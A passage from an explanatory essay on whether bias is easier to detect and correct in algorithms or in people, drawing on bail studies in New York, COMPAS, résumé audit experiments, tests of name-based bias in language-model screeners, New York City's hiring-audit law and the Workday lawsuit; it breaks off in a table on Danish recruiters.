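A replication with 1,503 people in the UK found a smaller difference in outrage, with a *d* of 0.26. Bigman and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people get angry at discrimination partly because they think the person responsible dislikes women, and are less likely to think that of an algorithm. In the study of 770 people, perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

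Outrage can lead people to demand punishment or organise for change, so less outrage could weaken the pressure to correct a bias. In one experiment, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. Other results suggest a weaker effect. The Norwegian workers were less outraged by the algorithm, but how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the human. In another experiment, 458 people rated their outrage at the company itself, and their ratings after learning of the discrimination did not differ significantly between the algorithm (65) and the human (60). Some of them were already annoyed that the company used an algorithm to screen applicants before they heard about any bias.

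Even the finding about motive is uncertain. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 participants attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same act. The drop in outrage has appeared in several samples, but there is less evidence that it makes companies less likely to fix the problem.

The psychologists Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge found that people see more bias in ratings they believe came from an algorithm than in their own, which could help with detection. In nine experiments for *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings after a photograph or name revealed something that should not have mattered, such as the driver's age or the host's race. They then saw a summary either of their own ratings or of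 ratings by an algorithm trained on them, and judged how much the irrelevant detail had influenced the results. Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings even when those ratings were identical to their own and they could earn a bonus for accurate judgments.

In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge explains that people check themselves for bias by asking whether they were thinking about race or sex. They usually don't remember doing so and conclude that they were fair. When they judge an algorithm, they have no thoughts to recall, so they look at the pattern of its decisions, where the bias is visible. In the final experiment, participants were more likely to correct ratings attributed to an algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased.

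These results are compatible with Bigman's because the comparisons differ. Bigman and colleagues compared an algorithm with another person and told participants about the discrimination. Celiktutan and colleagues compared an algorithm with the participants themselves and asked them to judge the bias. Celiktutan's participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, so a manager might learn as much from having a colleague review the file. Participants also lost nothing by making corrections, whereas a firm might have to pay for a new model and admit that the old one was unfair.

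### The institution with and without the algorithm

Critics who reject the comparison between algorithms and people start from the fact that software rarely decides alone. Hill, in *Observation of Bias*, points out that "AI is biased, and so are people" is no argument for using either. She prefers people because they sometimes recognise their own bias and AI systems do not. By people she means clerks, institutions that investigate their own practices, and a society that eventually notices who is being left out. Institutions and society can also watch software, so her argument supports human oversight more clearly than it supports human decisions.

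Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that it matters whether we compare an algorithm with people's real decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with those of an ideal world without discrimination. If real decisions are the standard, we have to compare an employer's hiring with the software to its hiring without it. With the pymetrics system, the employer makes many of the choices. Each client picked the employees whom its model learned to favour. Some clients then used a yes or no, while others sorted applicants into three or five bands. Testing the model alone would miss any bias from how a client used those bands.

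Biased software can also make the people who use it more biased. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments in which participants worked with accurate or biased algorithms. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the biased one had increased their bias by as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. An institution that corrects its software could therefore still have staff who picked up the old bias, and asking them about it would not reveal much.

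Evidence on the combined effect of algorithms and human judgment is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite some studies in which firms found better or less traditional candidates by following an algorithm's recommendations, and another in which people who used recommendations discriminated more than people who judged alone.

Mullainathan's supporters can accept that institutions are the right thing to compare and still argue that bias is easier to detect in one that uses an algorithm. If a firm stores each recommendation with the final decision, an investigator can see when and for whom staff overruled the software, as judges sometimes overrule risk scores. A firm without the software has only the final decision. But firms often don't keep the two records together. Even with 4.2 million applications, Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how hiring managers had used the recommendations.

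## Bail: the same measure applied to judges and to risk scores

Criminal courts record every bail decision and what released defendants did afterward, so researchers can measure bias in judges and software the same way. Arnold and colleagues applied their equal-risk definition of bias to New York City's bail judges and to algorithms that could have made the same decisions. The data cover 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. The gap in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct (a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime) was 4.2 percentage points for the judges and 7.9 for a machine-learning model.

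### Estimating outcomes that nobody saw

The selective labels problem arises here because judges kept 27% of these defendants in jail, so we can't observe what those defendants would have done if released. Researchers can work around this because New York assigns judges to courtrooms and shifts on a rotating calendar, and defendants appear before whichever judge is sitting shortly after their arrest. Judges who work the same shifts therefore see similar mixes of defendants, almost as if cases were assigned at random.

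If a judge released everyone, none of her defendants' outcomes would be hidden. The misconduct rate among her white defendants would then be a good estimate of the rate for white defendants in general, and likewise for Black defendants. No judge released everyone, but some came fairly close. For each race, Arnold and colleagues plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. People released by more lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates, presumably because those judges released riskier people. By extending the trend to a release rate of 100%, the researchers estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

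Of every 100 white defendants, the judges released about 77. About 20 of those got into trouble and 56 did not. If 35 of the 100 would get into trouble when released, the other 65 are harmless, so the judges released 56 of 65 harmless white defendants, or 86%. The same calculation for Black defendants gives 46 of 56, or 82%. It requires knowing how many of the jailed defendants were harmless, but not which ones.

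The method is weakest where it extends the trend beyond the most lenient judges. Using a straight line instead of the flexible curve behind the figures above raises the estimate of the judges' bias from 4.2 points to 5.4. For the bias to disappear with the white misconduct rate held at 34.6%, the Black rate would have to be 51.6%, which would make the difference in risk between the groups nearly twice as large as estimated.

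### What the judges did

The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 points. Adjusting for the court and the time of the hearing reduces the gap to 6.8 points, of which 4.2 remain when comparing defendants of equal risk. Arnold and colleagues estimate that closing this equal-risk gap would have meant releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year. Also adjusting for criminal record and type of charge would have understated the equal-risk gap by 0.7 points.

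The study also found that about 87% of judges released white defendants more readily than equally risky Black defendants, and that a judge's estimated bias in the first half of their cases helped predict their bias in the second half. Detecting this human bias required a scheduling system that happened to resemble an experiment and a large, complete set of records that included race, but it did not require a sting operation like the fake résumés.

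Explaining the judges' bias was harder than measuring it, because Arnold and colleagues had to assume a model of how judges make decisions from what they see. Under that model, white defendants whom judges were barely willing to release had a 65% chance of misconduct, compared with 58% for Black defendants at the same threshold, so judges were holding Black defendants to a stricter standard. Judges also seemed to have less reliable information about Black defendants and to rely on the group's higher average risk.

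### What an algorithm would have done

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) trained a model on the released defendants from the same New York data. It predicted misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without using race, ethnicity or gender. They had it recommend release for the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, to match the city's actual release rate. The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants, and 7.9 points of that gap remained between defendants of equal risk. A simpler model, resembling a risk tool that many courts use, had an equal-risk gap of 6.7 points.

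The 7.9 can be rebuilt from published figures. For each race, let *T* be the share of defendants recommended for release, *μ* the share who would commit misconduct if released, and *ρ* the share who are both recommended for release and would commit misconduct. Then:

release rate among harmless defendants = (*T* − *ρ*) / (1 − *μ*)

release rate among those who would commit misconduct = *ρ* / *μ*

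The bias is the average of the two racial gaps in these rates, weighted by how common each type of defendant is:

bias = (gap among the harmless) × (1 − *M*) + (gap among the rest) × *M*

Here *M* is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct. The values of *μ* are 0.346 for white defendants and 0.436 for Black defendants. The values of *ρ*, which also come from extending a trend across judges, are 0.226 and 0.213 respectively. White defendants were 47.8% of the sample, so *M* is 0.393. The average release rate was 73%, with a 10.4-point gap, so *T* is about 0.784 for white defendants and 0.680 for Black defendants. The table gives the results and the same calculation for the judges' raw release rates. The gaps are computed before rounding.

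| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges: harmless defendants | 86.1% | 82.3% | 3.8 |
| Judges: defendants who would commit misconduct | 59.0% | 53.0% | 6.0 |
| Model: harmless defendants | 85.4% | 82.9% | 2.5 |
| Model: defendants who would commit misconduct | 65.3% | 48.9% | 16.5 |

For the model, 2.5 × 0.607 + 16.5 × 0.393 is 8.0 points, which differs from the published 7.9 only because the inputs are rounded. For the judges, the result is 4.7 points, compared with the published 4.2, because the published figure also adjusts for court and time.

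Most of the model's bias comes from leniency towards white defendants who would go on to miss court or be rearrested. Among harmless defendants, the model's racial gap looks slightly smaller than the judges', and Arnold and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the model's gap from zero. Someone who cares about equal treatment at every level of risk should therefore prefer the judges to this model, but someone whose only concern is the jailing of harmless people has no clear reason to prefer either.

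### COMPAS: the same data, different measures

The best-known dispute about risk scores was also about which errors to count. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS risk scores for several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was later arrested again. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups because defendants with similar scores reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

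Both descriptions were broadly accurate, but the scores could not meet both standards at once because the groups had different rearrest rates. The formula was a trade secret, yet outsiders could measure its errors because the scores and arrest records were public. They could not settle whether those errors amounted to a bias that Northpointe ought to correct. The equal-risk measure used in New York is closer to ProPublica's standard, because it compares people who behave alike rather than people who receive the same score.

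### How far the New York comparison goes

The judges' figure of 4.2 comes from real decisions, for which a local nonprofit gave them a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist. The model's figure of 7.9 comes from recommendations that no judge ever saw. Because the study compares judges who had a simple tool with a more complex tool on its own, the two figures don't establish that algorithms are nearly twice as biased as judges.

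The model may also be a poor example of what software can do. The published figures imply a misconduct rate of about 30% among the people it would have released, the same as among the people the judges released. A model trained on all defendants, not just those released, might have done better.

Bias varied across judges with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so a judge one standard deviation above the average was as biased as the model. If the judges' biases follow a bell curve, about one judge in six was more biased than the model.

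Both figures also depend on arrests. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the data overstate their risk, and the true bias against them is probably larger than measured. For the judges, at least, counting only missed court dates gave a similar result.

The New York findings seem to conflict with *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg et al. found that an algorithm could make more accurate bail decisions than judges while reducing racial disparities. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites their estimate that delegating bail decisions to an algorithm could cut the jail population by 42% without changing crime rates.

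The two results are compatible because the 2018 study concerns what an algorithm can achieve, while the 7.9 figure describes an algorithm that nobody had tried to make fair. A designer can change the release rate as well as the ranking of defendants. Cutting detention by 42% in New York would raise the release rate from 73% to about 84%, and fewer Black defendants would be in jail even if the ranking stayed the same. A higher release rate alone would not remove the bias, since Arnold and colleagues found it at every release rate except the very highest. The designer would also have to change how the model scores people.

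An algorithm's bias would also be harder to measure after it had replaced the judges. Arnold and colleagues could measure the model's bias only because judges disagreed about whom to release, so the researchers could see how riskier defendants behaved when lenient judges released them. If one algorithm made every decision by one fixed rule, nobody would learn how the people it always detained would have behaved if released. A court could solve this by releasing a few of them at random, if it were willing to.

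### Two corrections that worked on paper

A model's bias can be traced to its inputs much more directly than a judge's. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) studies linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. The bias in such a model is the sum of each input's weight times the racial gap in that input among people of equal risk. Suppose Black defendants are 5 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants of the same risk, and a conviction adds 10 points to the score. That input then raises Black defendants' scores by an average of half a point relative to those white defendants' scores. In the New York data, all the inputs differed by race at equal risk, and nearly all pushed Black defendants' scores up.

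The repair is to subtract these gaps from the inputs before building the model. In the example, the program would subtract 0.05 from the conviction entry of every Black defendant. A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants of equal risk, and the repaired model removed that difference. This gap is in predicted risk, so it can't be compared with the 7.9-point gap in release recommendations. The repaired model was also more accurate. The average squared difference between its predictions and the outcomes was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

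The gains in fairness and accuracy came from different changes, although Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch". Correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants by itself lowered the squared error by about 12.5%, and removing the bias then raised it slightly. That increase is small enough that a court could easily accept it, but a court that had already corrected for the missing outcomes would lose some accuracy by removing the bias.

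Arnold and colleagues also simulated correcting the judges' bias with quotas that set each judge's release rates by race to remove the bias estimated for that judge. Applying quotas to the most biased fifth of judges reduced the average bias by 36%, and applying them to all judges almost eliminated it, even though the estimates for individual judges were noisy. The quotas had to target the racial gap in release rates among defendants of equal risk. When they equalised raw release rates instead, they left a bias of nearly 2 points against white defendants.

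Quotas would avoid Mullainathan's main worry about correcting people, because no judge would have to change their beliefs. But a quota only sets how many defendants a judge releases. The judge still chooses which ones, and the simulation assumes that judges would comply and keep ranking defendants as before. A repaired algorithm changes the ranking itself, and a court could install it for all its judges at once.

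Both remedies use race explicitly, so they face the same legal obstacle. The repaired model can give a Black and a white defendant with identical files different scores, which may count as disparate treatment. Leaving the model alone risks a claim of disparate impact. Arnold and colleagues describe the legal standing of their repair as unclear and set aside the legality of the quotas. The legal risk of leaving a biased model alone has fallen now that federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact, but the risk of repairing it has not.

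Both corrections are calculations on New York cases from 2008 to 2013, and neither appears to have been put into practice. On this evidence, bias is easier to trace and repair in the software than in the judges, but so far only in calculations.

### What judges do with a score

Judges could ignore even a perfectly corrected risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

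A judge might override the algorithm because of a preference for releasing more people rather than a different view of who is risky. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. As in the New York studies, they estimated the missing outcomes by extending the trend across judges of varying leniency.

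They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than choosing defendants at random, although the second estimate is imprecise. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 points, or about 15%. About 15.9% of the people the judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released, which implies that the people they detained were safer on average than those they let go.

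The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of information the score left out, such as mental health and substance abuse. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave much more weight to demographic factors, including race, than the stronger judges did. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone unrelated had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

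In this city, only about a third of the judges had a smaller gap between white and non-white defendants of equal risk than the algorithm would have had alone. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, which is evidence against the idea that the others were giving up accuracy for racial equality. In New York, by contrast, the average judge was less biased than the model. The two cities used different algorithms and grouped defendants differently, so neither result shows how judges and software compare in general.

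Bail suits this comparison because the judge has one narrow legal aim. In sentencing, judges may legitimately pursue several aims, so departing from a risk score is not necessarily a mistake. For example, a judge may go easier on a 19-year-old with a high score because a sentence is also meant to reflect blame. Albright cites Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's work on sentencing among the evidence that people may respond to a score differently depending on a defendant's age or social position. Arnold and colleagues describe the findings on algorithms used alongside human decision-makers, including Stevenson and Doleac's, as mixed for both racial disparities and accuracy.

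A clear recommendation can change what judges do, even when it gives them no new information about the defendant. Kentucky judges could already hear whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, though judges could overrule this by giving a brief reason over the phone. Albright compared cases just below and just above the high-risk cutoff, before and after the law took effect, and found that the recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to set bail without money in these borderline cases.

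Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, because a judge who followed the state's advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. This suggests a way to correct an institution without persuading anyone that they are biased, though the Kentucky law was meant to reduce jail crowding, not racial bias. The law reduced money bail in general, and whether a recommendation like this narrows a racial gap depends on which judges follow it and which defendants they see.

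Such a change also may not last. The legislature could set the cutoff anywhere. About 90% of defendants fell in the low and moderate groups, although judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after officials removed the recommendations to release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the study doesn't show how much of the fall the missing recommendations caused.

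## Hiring: what audits of employers and of software reveal

Hiring allows a cleaner comparison of human and software bias than bail does, because researchers can send matched fictitious applications to employers and run similar ones through software. Hiring also shows whether people run such tests when they can.

### Audits of employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with distinctively Black names and 9.7% of those with distinctively white names. Most ads received only four résumés, so an employer who called one white applicant and no Black applicant might have done so by chance. The study therefore showed discrimination across employers but did not identify which of them discriminated.

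In the 83,000-application experiment mentioned earlier, Kline, Rose and Walters got around this by sending an average of about 770 applications to each of 108 large companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports the result as a drop of 2.1 percentage points in the contact rate for distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 points, the gap within the same employer and occupation.

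The variation in discrimination among companies matters more here than the average. Kline and his colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a statistical standard under which they expected about 5% of such findings to be wrong. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps in contact rates accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. In 2024 the three economists published grades for 97 of the companies and named them.

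A large enough experiment can attribute human discrimination to a firm, which weakens one part of Mullainathan's argument. But it cannot show which recruiter was responsible or why the firm rejected a particular real applicant, and it will miss firms whose gaps are small.

The experiment may also have measured the effects of software as well as human decisions. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, cites an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes some automated processing. A program may therefore process a fictitious application to a large company before a recruiter sees it. The audit measures what the whole institution does, which is what matters to applicants, but it cannot show how much of the gap comes from recruiters and how much from software.

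Repeatedly detecting discrimination in hiring has not done much to correct it. A review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

### The same test on language models

Gao and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on 14 language models. They used 6,006 real entry-level job postings, sampled to match the mix of firms in the 108-employer study, and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only the name differed. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time and asked whether to offer a phone screen, yes or no. A second test compared men and women in 48,048 pairs for 13 of the models.

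In the table, a positive gap favours white or male candidates and a negative gap favours Black or female candidates. A dagger marks gaps that are not statistically distinguishable from zero after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Model | Released | Candidates advanced in the race test | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
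| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37† | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
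| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40† | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18† |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only the oldest model favoured white candidates, and it also favoured men. Seven of the 13 newer models favoured Black candidates by a clear margin, and nine of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women. Gao and colleagues think the shift comes from changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text, but they did not test this. They consider a gap in either direction unfair.

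Gaps in percentage points can mislead when models advance very different shares of candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of candidates, so its 2.12-point race gap gives Black candidates an impact ratio of about 0.98. In the 2004 experiment, where callbacks were rare, a gap about 1.5 times as large gave a ratio of 0.67. The only gap in the table that fails the four-fifths rule is Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women, which gives men a ratio of about 0.79.

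A gap near zero also does not mean that the name made no difference. Only the pairs in which the model gave the two candidates different answers contribute to the gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white candidate got a yes, *c* the number in which only the Black candidate did, and *N* the number of pairs:

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* is 953 and *c* is 443, so the gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 points. For GPT-5.4-mini, *b* is 871 and *c* is 904, so the gap nearly vanishes. Yet GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues had turned off the random variation in the models' answers, so the names presumably caused most of these differences. With GPT-5.4-mini, they hurt Black and white candidates about equally often, which is fair to the groups on average but still unfair to anyone who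 lost an interview because of a name.

The result also depends on what a researcher asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made 12 versions of each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, while names, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive wording changed. The researchers prompted five models to assess every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior human resources expert. They planned 1,490,400 requests, including requests for salary estimates, job recommendations and short written assessments.

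In all ten combinations of model and role, average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Differences by race were less consistent. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. It advanced women more often than men in Gao's test, but in Keita's, acting as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated that the white male versions would earn $899 more on average than the white female versions. An auditor who looked only at who gets an interview would have missed the salary gap.

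The salary gap also reflects differences in wording, however. The male versions carried adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Stereotypically male wording raised the salary estimate in all eight cases they tested. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, and in those cases accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Whether the part due to wording counts as bias depends on whether an employer should pay more for someone described as decisive, and so on whether an audit should hold such wording fixed.

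A screener can treat groups equally and still choose badly, since a coin toss would show no racial gap. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models could recognise the better candidate. They built pairs of résumés from 186 real job descriptions, then removed some required qualifications or added some preferred ones, so that they knew which résumé was stronger. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96% of pairs, but many models did worse, especially when the résumés were similar. When two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one even when they could decline to choose.

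### What the software tests save

Speed is the clearest advantage of auditing software. Gao's team of three collected about 1.9 million yes-or-no decisions, more than 20 times the number of applications in the 108-employer experiment. They needed no phone lines or voicemail, and they could test a new model as soon as it came out. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, argue in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) that audits built by hand cannot keep up with firms that keep retraining their software. They use language models to write the test résumés and a program to produce the audit report.

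But part of this saving comes from testing less. Kline and his colleagues tested the decisions of real employers. Gao and colleagues tested general-purpose models, mostly small and cheap ones, with one prompt, and a company selling a hiring product may add its own instructions, filters and training. The set-up can greatly affect the results. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both used the same postings and similar profiles. Keita and colleagues also cite a study in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. Learning how a particular employer's system treats people requires testing that system, which usually only the employer or its supplier can do.

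### New York City's audit law

Employers sometimes test their own tools. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had found that a hiring tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". They made it ignore that term but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, and the company later scrapped it. The bias was easy enough to find from inside the company, but the public learned of it only because people familiar with the work talked to a reporter.

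New York City tried to make such testing compulsory and public. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. It does not have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and still comply, although other discrimination laws would apply.

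For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The paper does not conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law by posting no audit, because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Of two employers using identical software, one could therefore need an audit and the other not, depending on how much weight each gives the score.

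An outsider cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Some of the 373 employers may have had no such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law. Some may have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and kept them private. The paper calls this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer has complied.

Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. The paper puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year in theory, and notes that a discrimination case could cost much more. A published impact ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring such a case. The law requires no similar disclosure about human recruiters, so applicants who would prefer a human reviewer cannot compare recruiters with the software. An employer can also avoid the audit by giving its recruiters' opinions more weight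 than the software's score, whether or not those recruiters are fairer.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city kept no central register, and some employers overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

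The published audits were often hard to interpret. An employer may rely on figures pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so its own applicants may be only a small part of the data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some cases the auditor had generated the scores with a random number generator, so the audit contained no information about how the tool treats applicants.

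Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. Both figures can be true because each audit reports many ratios, so it is common for one to be low. A low ratio may reflect a real problem or a small group of applicants.

### How missing data change an impact ratio

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found some of this information missing in 83% of the audits they collected, and in several audits the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The audits leave these applicants out of the calculation, which can change the result a good deal.

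Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule. Now suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the range of possible selection rates for a group by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to it. If *s* is the number of known members selected, *n* the number of known members who applied and *x* the number of unknown applicants, then:

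*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

With *s* = 40, *n* = 100 and *x* = 20, the women's selection rate is between 0.33 (40/120) and 0.50 (60/120). Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.67 and 1.00. A published figure of 0.8 is therefore consistent with either a clear failure of the rule or no gap at all.

These are extreme cases, since the 20 unknown applicants are unlikely to be all women and either all selected or all rejected. If ten of them were women and the men's selection rate stayed at 0.5, the ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91. In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, 28% could have been. An employer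 could narrow the range by publishing how many of the unknown applicants its tool selected, which it should already know.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material. It also reports that 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

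The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office on possible violations. This looks more like a failure of effort than of technology, since other officials found many more problems in the same documents. New York passed an audit law without the kind of regulator Mullainathan had called for. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

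### The Workday lawsuit

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence that an audit law lets it keep private. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to thousands of employers, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

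On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to stop the plaintiffs from suing on behalf of what could be millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that employers, not Workday, decided whom to reject, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored or ranked most of the 15,000 people. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

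Workday also makes a statistical argument. The plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not, and the company says both groups rejected them or did not reply. If the features were harming the plaintiffs, we would expect worse results from the first group. But this is the defendant's summary of the plaintiffs' own accounts, and the two groups of employers may differ in many other ways. A proper test would run the same applications with the features on and off, which Workday is much better placed to do than the plaintiffs.

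The case also shows that plaintiffs can obtain records and still lack the data they need. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it, even though the 15,000 people joined an age discrimination claim. Three years into the lawsuit, the parties still disagree about whether the software assessed most of those people.

### Recruiters working with algorithms

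In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters who could see an algorithm's suggestions before choosing candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya also works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, the algorithm has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can ignore.

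The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each month, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter.

| Who chose the candidates | Average ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
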